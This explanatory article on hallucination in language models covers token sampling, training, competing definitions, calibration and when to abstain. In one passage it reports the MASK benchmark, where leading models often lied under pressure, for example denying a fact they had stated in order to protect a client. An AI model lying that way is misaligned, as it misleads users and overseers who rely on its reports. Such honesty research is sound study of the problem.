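# Hallucination in language models: confident false statements, honest uncertainty and unreliable self-knowledge

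## How a chatbot comes to state a fact

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to hold conversations. They answer questions on almost any subject, usually fluently and confidently, but some of their answers are false. When a model states something plausible but false as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. In a typical case, someone asks a chatbot when a little-known person was born, and it gives an exact but wrong date, where a careful person would have said "I don't know".

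In sixteenth-century English, to "hallucinate" was to be mistaken or misled, according to Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023), and the sense of seeing things that are not there came about a century later. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, traces two separate lines of use in computing, one for text and one for images. On the text side, Tait, in *Automatic summarising of English texts*, a Cambridge thesis of 1982, complained that an earlier program called FRUMP would "see in the incoming text a text which fits its expectations". In work on images the word was not a criticism, and Eric Mjolsness used it in 1985 for producing clean fingerprint patterns from random input, as Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade did around 2000 for the extra pixels their software added to blurred faces. In 2015 Karpathy, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed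 that a small network trained on Wikipedia had produced a web address that did not exist, and remarked that "the model just hallucinated it". Researchers on machine translation and summarising meanwhile settled on a narrower meaning, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". A chatbot answering a question about a birthday often has no source text, and once chatbots reached the public, journalists and researchers stretched the word to cover invented facts of any kind.

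To see how an invented fact arises, it helps to follow one question, "When was X born?", through a model.

### Tokens

Software first splits the question into tokens, the units of text that a model takes in and produces. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, and "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can all be different tokens.

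Common words tend to have their own token, while rare words are split into several. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn," which is nine tokens long. "Chuck" is one token, but the rarer surname is split into "Mang" and "ione". So if X has an unusual name, the model has to combine the pieces of the name before it can retrieve anything about the person.

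### One token at a time

Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Karpathy illustrates the scores with a toy network that has only four tokens, the letters h, e, l and o. After reading "h", the network gives them scores of 1.0, 2.2, −3.0 and 4.1. At a temperature of 1 the formula makes that roughly 4%, 13%, less than 0.1% and 84%.

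The program then draws one token at random, in proportion to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the network to get new probabilities, and draws again, until it draws a token that marks the end. So-called reasoning models run the same loop for longer, first producing tokens that the user may never see, then the visible answer.

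Suppose the model's answer so far is "X was born on". The next token will probably be a month. If "March" has a probability of 10%, and "12" has a probability of 20% after "March", the model will write "March 12" with a probability of 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. The probability of every other date can be calculated the same way. The table shows these probabilities for X and for a famous person, Y, using invented figures.

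| Date in the answer | Probability for Y (famous) | Probability for X (little known) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 97% | 0.3% |
| March 12 | under 0.1% | 2% |
| July 20 | under 0.1% | 3% |
| October 9 | under 0.1% | 2% |
| November 30 | under 0.1% | 1% |
| Any one of the other 360 dates | under 0.1% | about 0.25% |

If someone asks about Y in two separate conversations, the answers will match about 94% of the time (0.97 × 0.97), compared with about 0.4% of the time for X. Three tries on X will almost certainly produce three different dates, of which at most one can be right. The model is the same on each try, and the dates differ only because of the random draw.

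Making the draw less random would make the model's answer about X more consistent, but no more likely to be true. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most probable token. At a temperature of 0.5, the letter "o" in Karpathy's example goes from 84% to 98%. At zero, the program takes the most probable token every time, so for X the model would keep repeating one weakly supported date.

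Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warns developers in its *Glossary* that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at zero temperature. The AI company Thinking Machines reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different texts. The main cause was that the number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds up numbers, and so the rounding. All 1,000 texts gave the physicist's birth date as May 11, 1918. They first differed in how they worded his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

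X's column is tidier than a real chatbot's would be. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a chatbot-style model, asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, picked 42 in 78% of the calls. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it picked 7 in 97%. When the researchers ruled out 42, it gave 37 about half the time. The probabilities are sharply peaked even though no fact makes 42 the right answer. A model could likewise give the same date for X on nearly every try while its weights hold no information about X. So although scattered answers are a good reason to distrust a model on a question, agreement among its answers is a much weaker reason to trust it.

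### Why a guess reads like a fact

After the words "X was born on", nearly every sensible continuation is a date. Many dates may be almost equally likely, but the program has to draw one, so the answer states a definite date. A user who asks about both people reads "Y was born on February 2" and "X was born on July 20", in the same grammar and tone. The user doesn't see that the first date had a probability of 97% and the second 3%.

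A chatbot's answer expresses doubt only if the model generates words that do so. "I don't know", "probably" and "I may be wrong about this" are sequences of tokens like any other, with their own probabilities, and the model has to sample them instead of sequences that contain a bare date. Much of this is settled at the very start of the reply, where the alternatives include a token that begins "I don't know" and one that begins "X was born on". The model can also give a less precise answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast the bluff "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". If the model has no information about the person, the vague reply would be right about one time in four, and the exact one about one time in 365.

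Kalai and colleagues reject the view that models hallucinate because they write one token at a time without looking ahead, and their reply seems right. A model that has written "was born on" has committed itself to a date, but a model that put most of its probability on "I don't know" would seldom get that far. Generating text token by token does not prevent this, since any set of probabilities over whole texts can be rewritten, with no loss, as probabilities for one token after another. Human speakers also produce one word at a time. Where the probability goes depends on training, which has not yet made a model's wording a dependable guide to its certainty. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) judge current models poor at conveying their own uncertainty faithfully.

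### Where the probabilities come from

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that the actual next tokens would score a little higher. In Karpathy's toy example, the training text was "hello", so the correct letter after "h" was "e". One adjustment might raise the score for "e" from 2.2 to 2.3 and slightly lower the scores for the other letters.

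No one marks the sentences in the training text as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall pattern. A birth date from a careful biography and one from a careless web page train the network in the same way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of training creates statistical pressure towards hallucination.

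Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, watched birth dates enter a network's weights. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a birthplace and four other attributes, and tested them on new wordings so that a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. Learning went through three phases:

- The network quickly picked up the overall spread of values, meaning which dates and places turn up and how often. At this point it did as well as anything could that had no information about individuals.
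- Its performance then stood still, for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
- Only after that did it begin to link particular people to particular dates.

X's column in the table resembles the networks' predictions at the end of the first phase. But as soon as the networks started to learn facts about individuals, they also started to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data, though they were less confident about them than about people they had trained on. These were tiny networks, with about 44 million weights, trained on an artificial task. If large models behave similarly, the real probabilities for an unknown person will be more concentrated than the invented ones above, and concentrated on the wrong answers.

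Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has no particular tendency to reply to it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Given "When was X born?", a base model might well continue with another quiz question. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a small base model similarly treating an instruction as a passage to complete.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. The method is still next-token prediction, but only the tokens of the response count towards the adjustment, as *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes. Training on preferences comes next. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings,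 and the language model trains to produce answers that this second network scores highly. Direct preference optimization, a variant that takes less compute, skips the second network and adjusts the model directly on the comparisons. Many developers also train the model on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test.

Developers can train several variants from one base model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three made from a single open base, including one trained on long written-out reasoning and one steered towards concise replies in conversation. All this training changes the probabilities but not the loop. A demonstration that answers an unanswerable question with "I don't know" makes that reply more probable in similar cases, and a demonstration that supplies a date anyway makes it less probable.

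### Recall and search

A chatbot can arrive at X's birthday in two ways. The first is recall, in which it retrieves the date from its weights. Zucchet and colleagues summarise earlier research on how this works. An early layer of the network combines the tokens of the name into one internal representation of the person. Later layers act somewhat like a lookup table of stored associations, with that representation as the key. A final step selects the relevant attribute, here the birth date, and uses it to predict the next token.

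The comparison with a table fails when the entry is missing. A database with no record for X returns an empty result, but a network still returns scores for every token, and the formula turns them into probabilities that add up to 100%. The model has to learn to produce a reply equivalent to "no record found".

The second route is search. The system sends a query to a search engine or a document collection and places the text it finds in the model's context window, which holds the text the model can draw on while it writes. The loop then runs as before, but if a retrieved page gives X's birthday as July 20, the probability of "July" after "X was born on" should jump from around 10% to close to 100%. Search helps most with obscure facts. Yona and colleagues cite a test question that asks on which American television station the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* first appeared. A few seconds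 of searching may well help more with that question than a great deal of extra pretraining.

Searching the web can introduce new errors. The page may be wrong, or may concern another person with the same name, and Anthropic notes that the method is only as good as the documents and the retrieval behind it. Yona and colleagues point out that a model with a poor sense of its own uncertainty will search when it doesn't need to, or fail to search when it should, and will struggle to weigh a retrieved page against what it recalls. A chatbot that can search may therefore still answer from its weights. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of a doctoral dissertation. None of them searched the web, and all three gave a wrong title.

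## What counts as a hallucination

The three wrong dissertation titles are hallucinations under every common definition. Researchers disagree about less clear cases, such as a guess that turns out to be right, a popular myth that a model repeats, or a wrong date with "I think" in front of it. Two teams that count different things can report very different hallucination rates for the same model. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error.

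The definitions differ mainly in what they compare a model's answer with.

### Comparing the answer with the world

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods". The statement has to be false, and it has to be plausible, which leaves out gibberish, something the best models rarely produce. Their formal version starts with a set of plausible texts and divides it into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. If *p̂* is the model's probability distribution over texts, its error rate is the probability that it produces a member of *E*:

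$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(E)$$

For hallucinations, *E* contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood in it. "I don't know" belongs to *V*.

This definition is close to what a user cares about, but it needs some qualifications. Fiction contains false statements, so Kalai and colleagues make an exception for falsehoods that are appropriate, such as those in a story the user asked for. The exception is reasonable, but it means that the text alone is not enough to identify a hallucination, because the same sentence can be a hallucination in a factual reply and harmless in a story. They also concede that some errors depend on what the user meant. If someone asks about "phones" and means land lines, an answer about cellphones may be true but still wrong for that user.

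### Comparing the answer with a document

Work on automatic summaries used a different test. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document, even if that part is true. One of their systems summarised an article about a London mayoral race and added the year, 2016, which was correct but was not in the article. They call such an addition a factual hallucination.

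Maynez and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by machines and some by BBC journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Over 90% of the hallucinations that added outside material were false, so in practice lack of support was a good sign that a claim was false. But the journalists' summaries also often contained true information that was missing from the article, and the researchers think such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary.

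*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. It treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness, which has some strange results. For example, if a model reproduces someone's real email address from its training data, the survey counts that as a form of hallucination because the address was not in the source text, though most people would call it a privacy leak.

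### Comparing the answer with the training data

When a chatbot answers from its weights, there is no document its answer has to match. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the training data as a source. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with either the training data or the prompt, and they treat factual error as a separate problem. They object to judging output against facts about the world because that requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial.

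They illustrate the difference with the Olympics. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks in December 2024 about the latest Summer Games. If the model answers Tokyo, 2021, it is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but the answer agrees with the training data and so is not a hallucination. Now suppose the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is factually correct, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

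The distinction is useful to developers because the remedies differ. They can train a model to decline when it lacks information, but a model with old information needs an update. The distinction is less useful to anyone else, because few outsiders can inspect a leading model's training data. Even Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia. They also accept support from any part of the data, so by their definition a model that repeats a conspiracy theory from one bad web page is not hallucinating, even though it misleads a user who believes the theory.

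### Comparing the answer with its expressed confidence

Kim and colleagues want to define hallucination more strictly, as "confident incorrectness". They count an answer as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. "I'm not sure, but maybe July 20" is therefore not a hallucination, even if the date is wrong, because it gives the reader a reason to check. They surveyed 24 researchers who had first-authored papers on hallucination, and 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty. Only four reported having done so in their own work.

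### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, and the words have changed meaning along the way:

- For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material that is in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not.
- In the 2022 survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic one is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts.
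- For Bang and colleagues, "intrinsic" means inconsistent with the prompt and "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the training data.
- Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for contradicting the user's prompt, and "extrinsic" for contradicting the training data or external reality.

The same phrase can be intrinsic or extrinsic depending on how the terms are defined. In one of the mayoral summaries, a system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article mentioned Khan only as a likely rival candidate and did not confirm that he had ever been mayor. Maynez and colleagues class the phrase as intrinsic because it garbles something in the article. It should be extrinsic by the survey's wording, since the article does not contradict it, but intrinsic by the wording in *HalluLens*, since the prompt does not support it.

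The meaning of "extrinsic hallucination" has drifted, so a rate from 2020 cannot be compared with one from 2025 without checking the definitions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this drift and an attempt to replace the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction with factuality and faithfulness, which are at least easier to tell apart.

### Eight hard cases

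The table applies each definition's wording to the same eight answers. The papers discuss only some of these cases, so several verdicts are inferences.

| Case | False about the world | Unsupported by a supplied document | Inconsistent with training data or prompt | Wrong, with no expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky guess that is true | No | No document to check | Yes, if the training data lack the fact | No |
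| A true claim absent from the supplied document | No | Yes | Unclear: the prompt lacks it, but the training data may support it | No |
| An error copied faithfully from training data | Yes | No document to check | No | Yes |
| An outdated fact | Yes | No document to check | No | Yes |
| Fiction that the user requested | No, by special exception | No document to check | Yes, if one reads the definition literally | No, as there is no correct answer |
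| A miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK | Yes | Yes, if the prompt counts as the document | Yes | Yes |
| A biography with one wrong detail | Yes, the whole text | Yes, if a supplied document does not support the detail | Yes, unless the training data contain the same error | Yes, for that detail |
| "I think it was July 20", when it was not | Yes, as the formal scheme ignores hedges | No document to check | Yes, unless the training data give that date | No |

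The letter miscount can qualify as a hallucination under all four definitions, although it looks little like an invented fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give the number only if it knew. The correct answer, 1, can be found by counting the letters in the question. In ten trials, the model answered 2 or 3. Meta's chatbot and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, and some of their answers were as high as 6 and 7.

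The likely reason is that the model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, and can count the letters only if it has learned how each token is spelled. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, writes the word out letter by letter and counts reliably. More facts in the training data may not have helped V3, whereas a model that gives a wrong birthday is missing a fact. The two failures look alike to a user but probably need different fixes.

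Calling the whole biography a hallucination is simple, but it treats one wrong middle name the same as an invented career. Kalai and colleagues suggest that one could count the errors instead, but a count would miss how much each error matters. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a program that summarises a doctor's consultation with a patient. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong care, while wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting would probably matter little.

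### Can one do without a definition?

Kees van Deemter's *The pitfalls of defining hallucination* (2024) examined existing classifications for systems that turn data into text, found them inadequate, and proposed a synthesis based on logic. It checks whether the text follows from the data and whether the data follow from the text. For example, if the data list a hotel called the Pickwick with a moderate price range, "The Pickwick is expensive" contradicts the data. "The Pickwick, in San Diego, is moderately priced" adds a location that the data don't include. "The Pickwick is a hotel" leaves out the price, which is an omission, not a hallucination.

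These logical relations are only as precise as the words in the claims. It is hard to say whether "The Pickwick is affordable" follows from a moderate price range, because "affordable" is vague and depends on who is paying. A long answer can contain dozens of such claims.

Kalai and colleagues, in their 2026 paper in *Nature*, prove their results for an abstract set of errors and leave open exactly which texts belong to it. They compare this to the theory of image classification, where one can analyze how well a program will learn to tell dogs from cats without deciding how to label a picture that contains both. This seems legitimate for a theorem that holds however one defines an error. Measuring a real model does require a definition, because a grader has to classify each answer.

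### Ordinary error

On most accounts hallucinations are a kind of error, but some errors, such as a misspelt greeting, are not hallucinations. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines a hallucination as an error in the output that reflects a false belief about some "reference world", which might be reality, a document or the state of a web page that the model is operating. Anyone who alleges a hallucination should therefore say which world they mean, what information about it the model had, and which source takes precedence if two conflict.

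That last requirement is a good one, and it would settle the Mars example. But the definition excludes less than it seems to, because nearly any false statement implies a false picture of something. A miscount of the Ds, for example, implies a word with two or three of them. The definition mainly excludes faults such as misspellings, where the text makes no false claim.

### Lying, and whether models have beliefs

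Hallucination differs from lying. Lying means asserting something the speaker believes is false, usually to deceive. If a model's weights contain no information about a person's birthday, the model has no belief about which date is right, so it is not lying when it answers "July 20".

One could object that the model does have a relevant belief. In the earlier example, the model gave July 20 a probability of only 3%. If that number is a degree of belief, the model took the date to be 97% likely to be wrong and asserted it anyway, which looks much like lying. But the number is the probability that the model will produce certain words, which can differ from the probability that those words are true. For example, a model writing a fairy tale gives a high probability to "Once upon a time there was a dragon" whether or not dragons ever existed.

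Whether a model has beliefs depends on what counts as a belief. If a belief requires understanding, or caring whether one is right, current models probably have none, in which case they cannot lie. On a less demanding view, a belief is whatever makes a system give the same answer under many wordings of a question and draw the right consequences from that answer. By that definition, a model may well believe something about Y's birthday and nothing about X's. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word in roughly this way, treating incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it. This definition seems better here, mainly because experiments can help show whether a model has beliefs in this sense.

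The MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025) measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. Researchers first ask the model about a fact in neutral circumstances and take the answer as its belief. They then put it under pressure to say otherwise, for example by instructing it to protect a client's reputation. Comparing the neutral answer with the truth measures accuracy, and comparing the answer under pressure with the neutral answer measures honesty. A model that repeats a myth in both settings is inaccurate but honest, while one that gets the fact right in the neutral setting and then denies it for the client is accurate but dishonest.

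Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and leading models of the time often lied under pressure. A neutral answer may not reveal a belief, since it may be a guess that the model happens to repeat. A model that follows instructions to play a press officer may also be acting rather than lying. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that dishonesty in models is just inaccuracy. They also suggest that making a model more knowledgeable will not by itself make it more honest.

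### Bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), argue that both "lying" and "hallucinating" are the wrong words. They borrow a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay *On Bullshit* describes people who talk without caring whether what they say is true. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for its truth.
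2. Programs like ChatGPT cannot be concerned with truth.
3. Their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact.
4. So what they produce is bullshit.

Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an attempt to deceive the audience about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. They are confident that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and they care about the label because metaphors shape how the public and policymakers understand a technology.

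Critics reply that the concept of bullshit does not fit language models. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* says Frankfurt was making a moral point about people, and *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* also objects to applying a moral category to a language model. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, and no one calls its readings bullshit. A passage from Frankfurt, quoted in the Language Log blog post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, supports the critics. It says the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", which describes hard bullshit. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, grants that hard bullshit is closer to what Frankfurt says at least some of the time, but finds Frankfurt inconsistent on the point.

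Hicks and colleagues can answer that they meant soft bullshit to apply without any intention, so the lack of a moral agent is no problem. But if everything a program produces without concern for truth is bullshit, then the correct birthday for Y is as much bullshit as the wrong one for X, and the label can't be used to tell them apart. The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because developers do train models towards correct answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals of accuracy inside models. Such a system may have no concern for truth in the human sense, but its behaviour is not indifferent to truth.

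### Confabulation

Some researchers prefer the term "confabulation" to "hallucination". In medicine, confabulation is the production of false memories, typically after brain damage, without intent to deceive. These researchers argue that a chatbot that invents a birthday perceives nothing and is filling a gap in what it has stored. Their term describes the birthday error better, but it fits the DEEPSEEK miscount poorly because the question contained everything needed to answer it. Like "hallucination", the term also borrows from human psychology.

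*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulations" in a narrower technical sense, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib with identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong, from lies in pursuit of a reward, and from systematic failures of reasoning. They do so because a method that looks for variation among answers can't detect errors that a model makes consistently.

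Two years later Kim and colleagues, with Yarin Gal as an author of both papers, used the same word for something close to the opposite. They ask a question again in many equivalent wordings, with varied instructions and sampling settings:

- If any version gets the right answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from an experiment in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", though they know that it was Noah's ark.
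- If no version gets the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation.
- If no version gets it right but at least one expresses doubt, the case counts as uncertainty and not as hallucination.

The sotorasib answer is therefore a confabulation under the 2024 paper's definition and a semantic illusion under the 2026 paper's. A myth that a model repeats however the question is worded is a confabulation only under the 2026 definition. Three different wrong birthdays for the same person could be confabulations under both.

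Kim and colleagues sensibly try to find out whether the model has the knowledge somewhere. Their labels stabilise after about ten rewordings, and they found that methods for correcting errors work much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. But their test can count a lucky guess as knowledge. A model that picks at random among 365 dates has about a 3% chance of hitting the right one in 10 independent tries, and about a 71% chance in 450, the number of combinations of 30 wordings, three instructions and five sampling settings. If a question has only two or three plausible answers, a few tries are enough to hit the right one by chance. The third rule is also odd, because a model that confidently gives a user a wrong date isn't counted as hallucinating if it would have said "I don't know" to another wording that the user never tried.

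### The working definition

From here on, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. Someone who knows the facts can apply this definition by reading the answer, without seeing the training data or deciding whether the model has beliefs or intentions. The definition covers outdated facts, myths copied from the training data and the miscounted Ds, because each misleads the reader in the same way. In a biography, each false statement counts as a separate hallucination.

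Under this definition, a true statement is never a hallucination. A summary that adds a true fact missing from its source is unfaithful to the source, but the added fact is not a hallucination. Neither is a birthday that a model guesses correctly, although guessing this way will mostly produce hallucinations. The phrase "presents as fact" excludes fiction that the user asked for and a wrong date that the model openly offers as a guess. Whether an answer expresses enough doubt to count as a guess is partly a matter of judgement, because "I think" can be a real warning or just a manner of speaking.

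## How honest uncertainty differs from a confident guess

"I think it was July 20" is a real warning only if the model is wrong more often when it writes "I think" than when it leaves the words out. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time with the words and 98% of the time without them, a reader has reason to trust the hedged answers less.

Honest uncertainty therefore has two parts, a chance of being right and a response that reflects that chance. X has only one birthday, so "July 20" is either right or wrong. The chance is the share of correct answers among all those the model gives on equally thin information. That share depends heavily on which answers are grouped together. A model might get 90% of the birthdays people ask about right, because most people ask about celebrities, but only 2% of the birthdays of people as obscure as X. If it answers the question about X with 90%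 confidence, it is badly overconfident, even though 90% is accurate for birthdays as a whole.

### Where confidence shows

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, its statements about its own certainty, and whether it answers at all.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's uncertainty, but they apply to wordings, not claims. Suppose a model gives 40% to "July 20", 30% to "20 July" and 5% to "the twentieth of July". Its probability for that date is the total, 75%. Adding up the wordings is easy for dates, but an explanation of why a bridge collapsed can be worded in too many ways to list.

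Users see a model's uncertainty only in what it writes, either as a number, such as "I'm 80% sure", or as a hedge, such as "probably" or "I would guess". The model has to learn to make the number match its chance of being right. Hedges are imprecise, since one reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%.

Whether a model answers or abstains is also a rough sign of its confidence. A student who answers every question on an exam may be sure of some answers and have no idea about others, especially if wrong answers aren't penalized. Similarly, a model's answer shows at most that its confidence was above some minimum, which depends on what the model learned in training about the penalty for errors.

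These signs can conflict. The model answered "July 20" for X without any caveat, though it gave that date a probability of only 3%. This was a confident guess, because the doubt showed only in the probabilities. An honest model would have written "I don't know", or given the date with a clear warning that it was almost certainly wrong.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

A model can give an answer a low probability because the question has several correct answers, rather than because it lacks knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a month with 31 days might give each of the seven correct months a probability of about 14%. Its answer would then vary between tries but always be right.

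Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. X's birthday is a definite date, which a birth certificate would supply. Kalai and colleagues use the term for facts like this, which a model can't work out from patterns in the rest of the data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the thing being asked about. Someone who knows exactly how a fair die is made still can't say which number will come up next. In work on language models, the term often also covers questions with several acceptable answers, like the one about the months.

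The right response depends on the kind of uncertainty. If a model lacks the knowledge, it should say so or search for it. If a question has several answers, the model can list them, give the odds, or ask which one the user means.

A model that confuses honest uncertainty with a confident guess can produce a hedge that only sounds honest. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match. ChatGPT replied that the letters "can stand for different things depending on context", then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. All three answers were wrong. ChatGPT acknowledged that the question was ambiguous, but not that it didn't know the answer. A reliable human assistant would have said "I don't know" or asked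 for more context.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is not sharp. A physicist with precise enough measurements of a throw could predict how the die will land, and a birthday that no one recorded may be impossible to find out. For a chatbot, the practical question is usually whether a search or a follow-up question could produce the missing information.

### Calibration and its limits

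The standard test of whether stated confidence is accurate comes from weather forecasting. Suppose a forecaster gives a chance of rain every morning. Kalai and colleagues explain that, at a minimum, her average forecast should match the share of days on which it rains. A stricter test makes the same comparison only for days when her forecast was above some level, such as 50%. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid set an even stricter standard, under which it should rain on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster who meets that standard is calibrated. Calibration is judged over many forecasts, so rain on one day with a 10% forecast doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated.

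To apply the test to a chatbot, one replaces "it rained" with "the answer was right". A common measure of calibration error groups answers by their stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 10 points.

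Real models can be badly calibrated. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields, reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that most models had calibration errors above 70%. A model that was right 10% of the time but always claimed to be 85% sure would have an error of 75%.

But a low calibration error doesn't show that a model is free of hallucinations, and a high one doesn't show that it hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues give an extreme example of each:

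- A model answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error is zero.
- A model answers every question correctly and states 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error is 100%, the maximum, although it never hallucinates.

The example of the always-right model is convincing, but the always-wrong model is less clear because it depends on what the user sees. If a chatbot writes "July 20, and there is no chance that this is right", it wastes the user's time but doesn't present the date as fact, so it isn't hallucinating by the working definition. The example is more convincing if the confidence score is only recorded in a log that no one reads, or if the user ignores it. Kalai and colleagues have such users in mind when they suggest that in many applications it may be better to withhold a low-confidence answer than to show it with a warning.

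A calibrated forecaster can also be useless. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A chatbot that gets 60% of questions right and claims 60% confidence in every answer has the same fault. To be useful, it needs to claim higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

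One way to penalise this fault is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always announces 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, while one who predicts every day correctly with full certainty scores 0. A chatbot that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, also scores 0, because its stated confidence always matches the outcome. A confidence score therefore can't replace checking whether the answers are any good.

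### When an answer is worth the risk

Even a model with accurate confidence needs a threshold for when to answer, and how high that threshold should be depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

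$$p - (1-p)L$$

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so a model should answer only if

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of *L* = 3, a model needs three right answers to make up for one wrong one, so it breaks even when it is right three times out of four.

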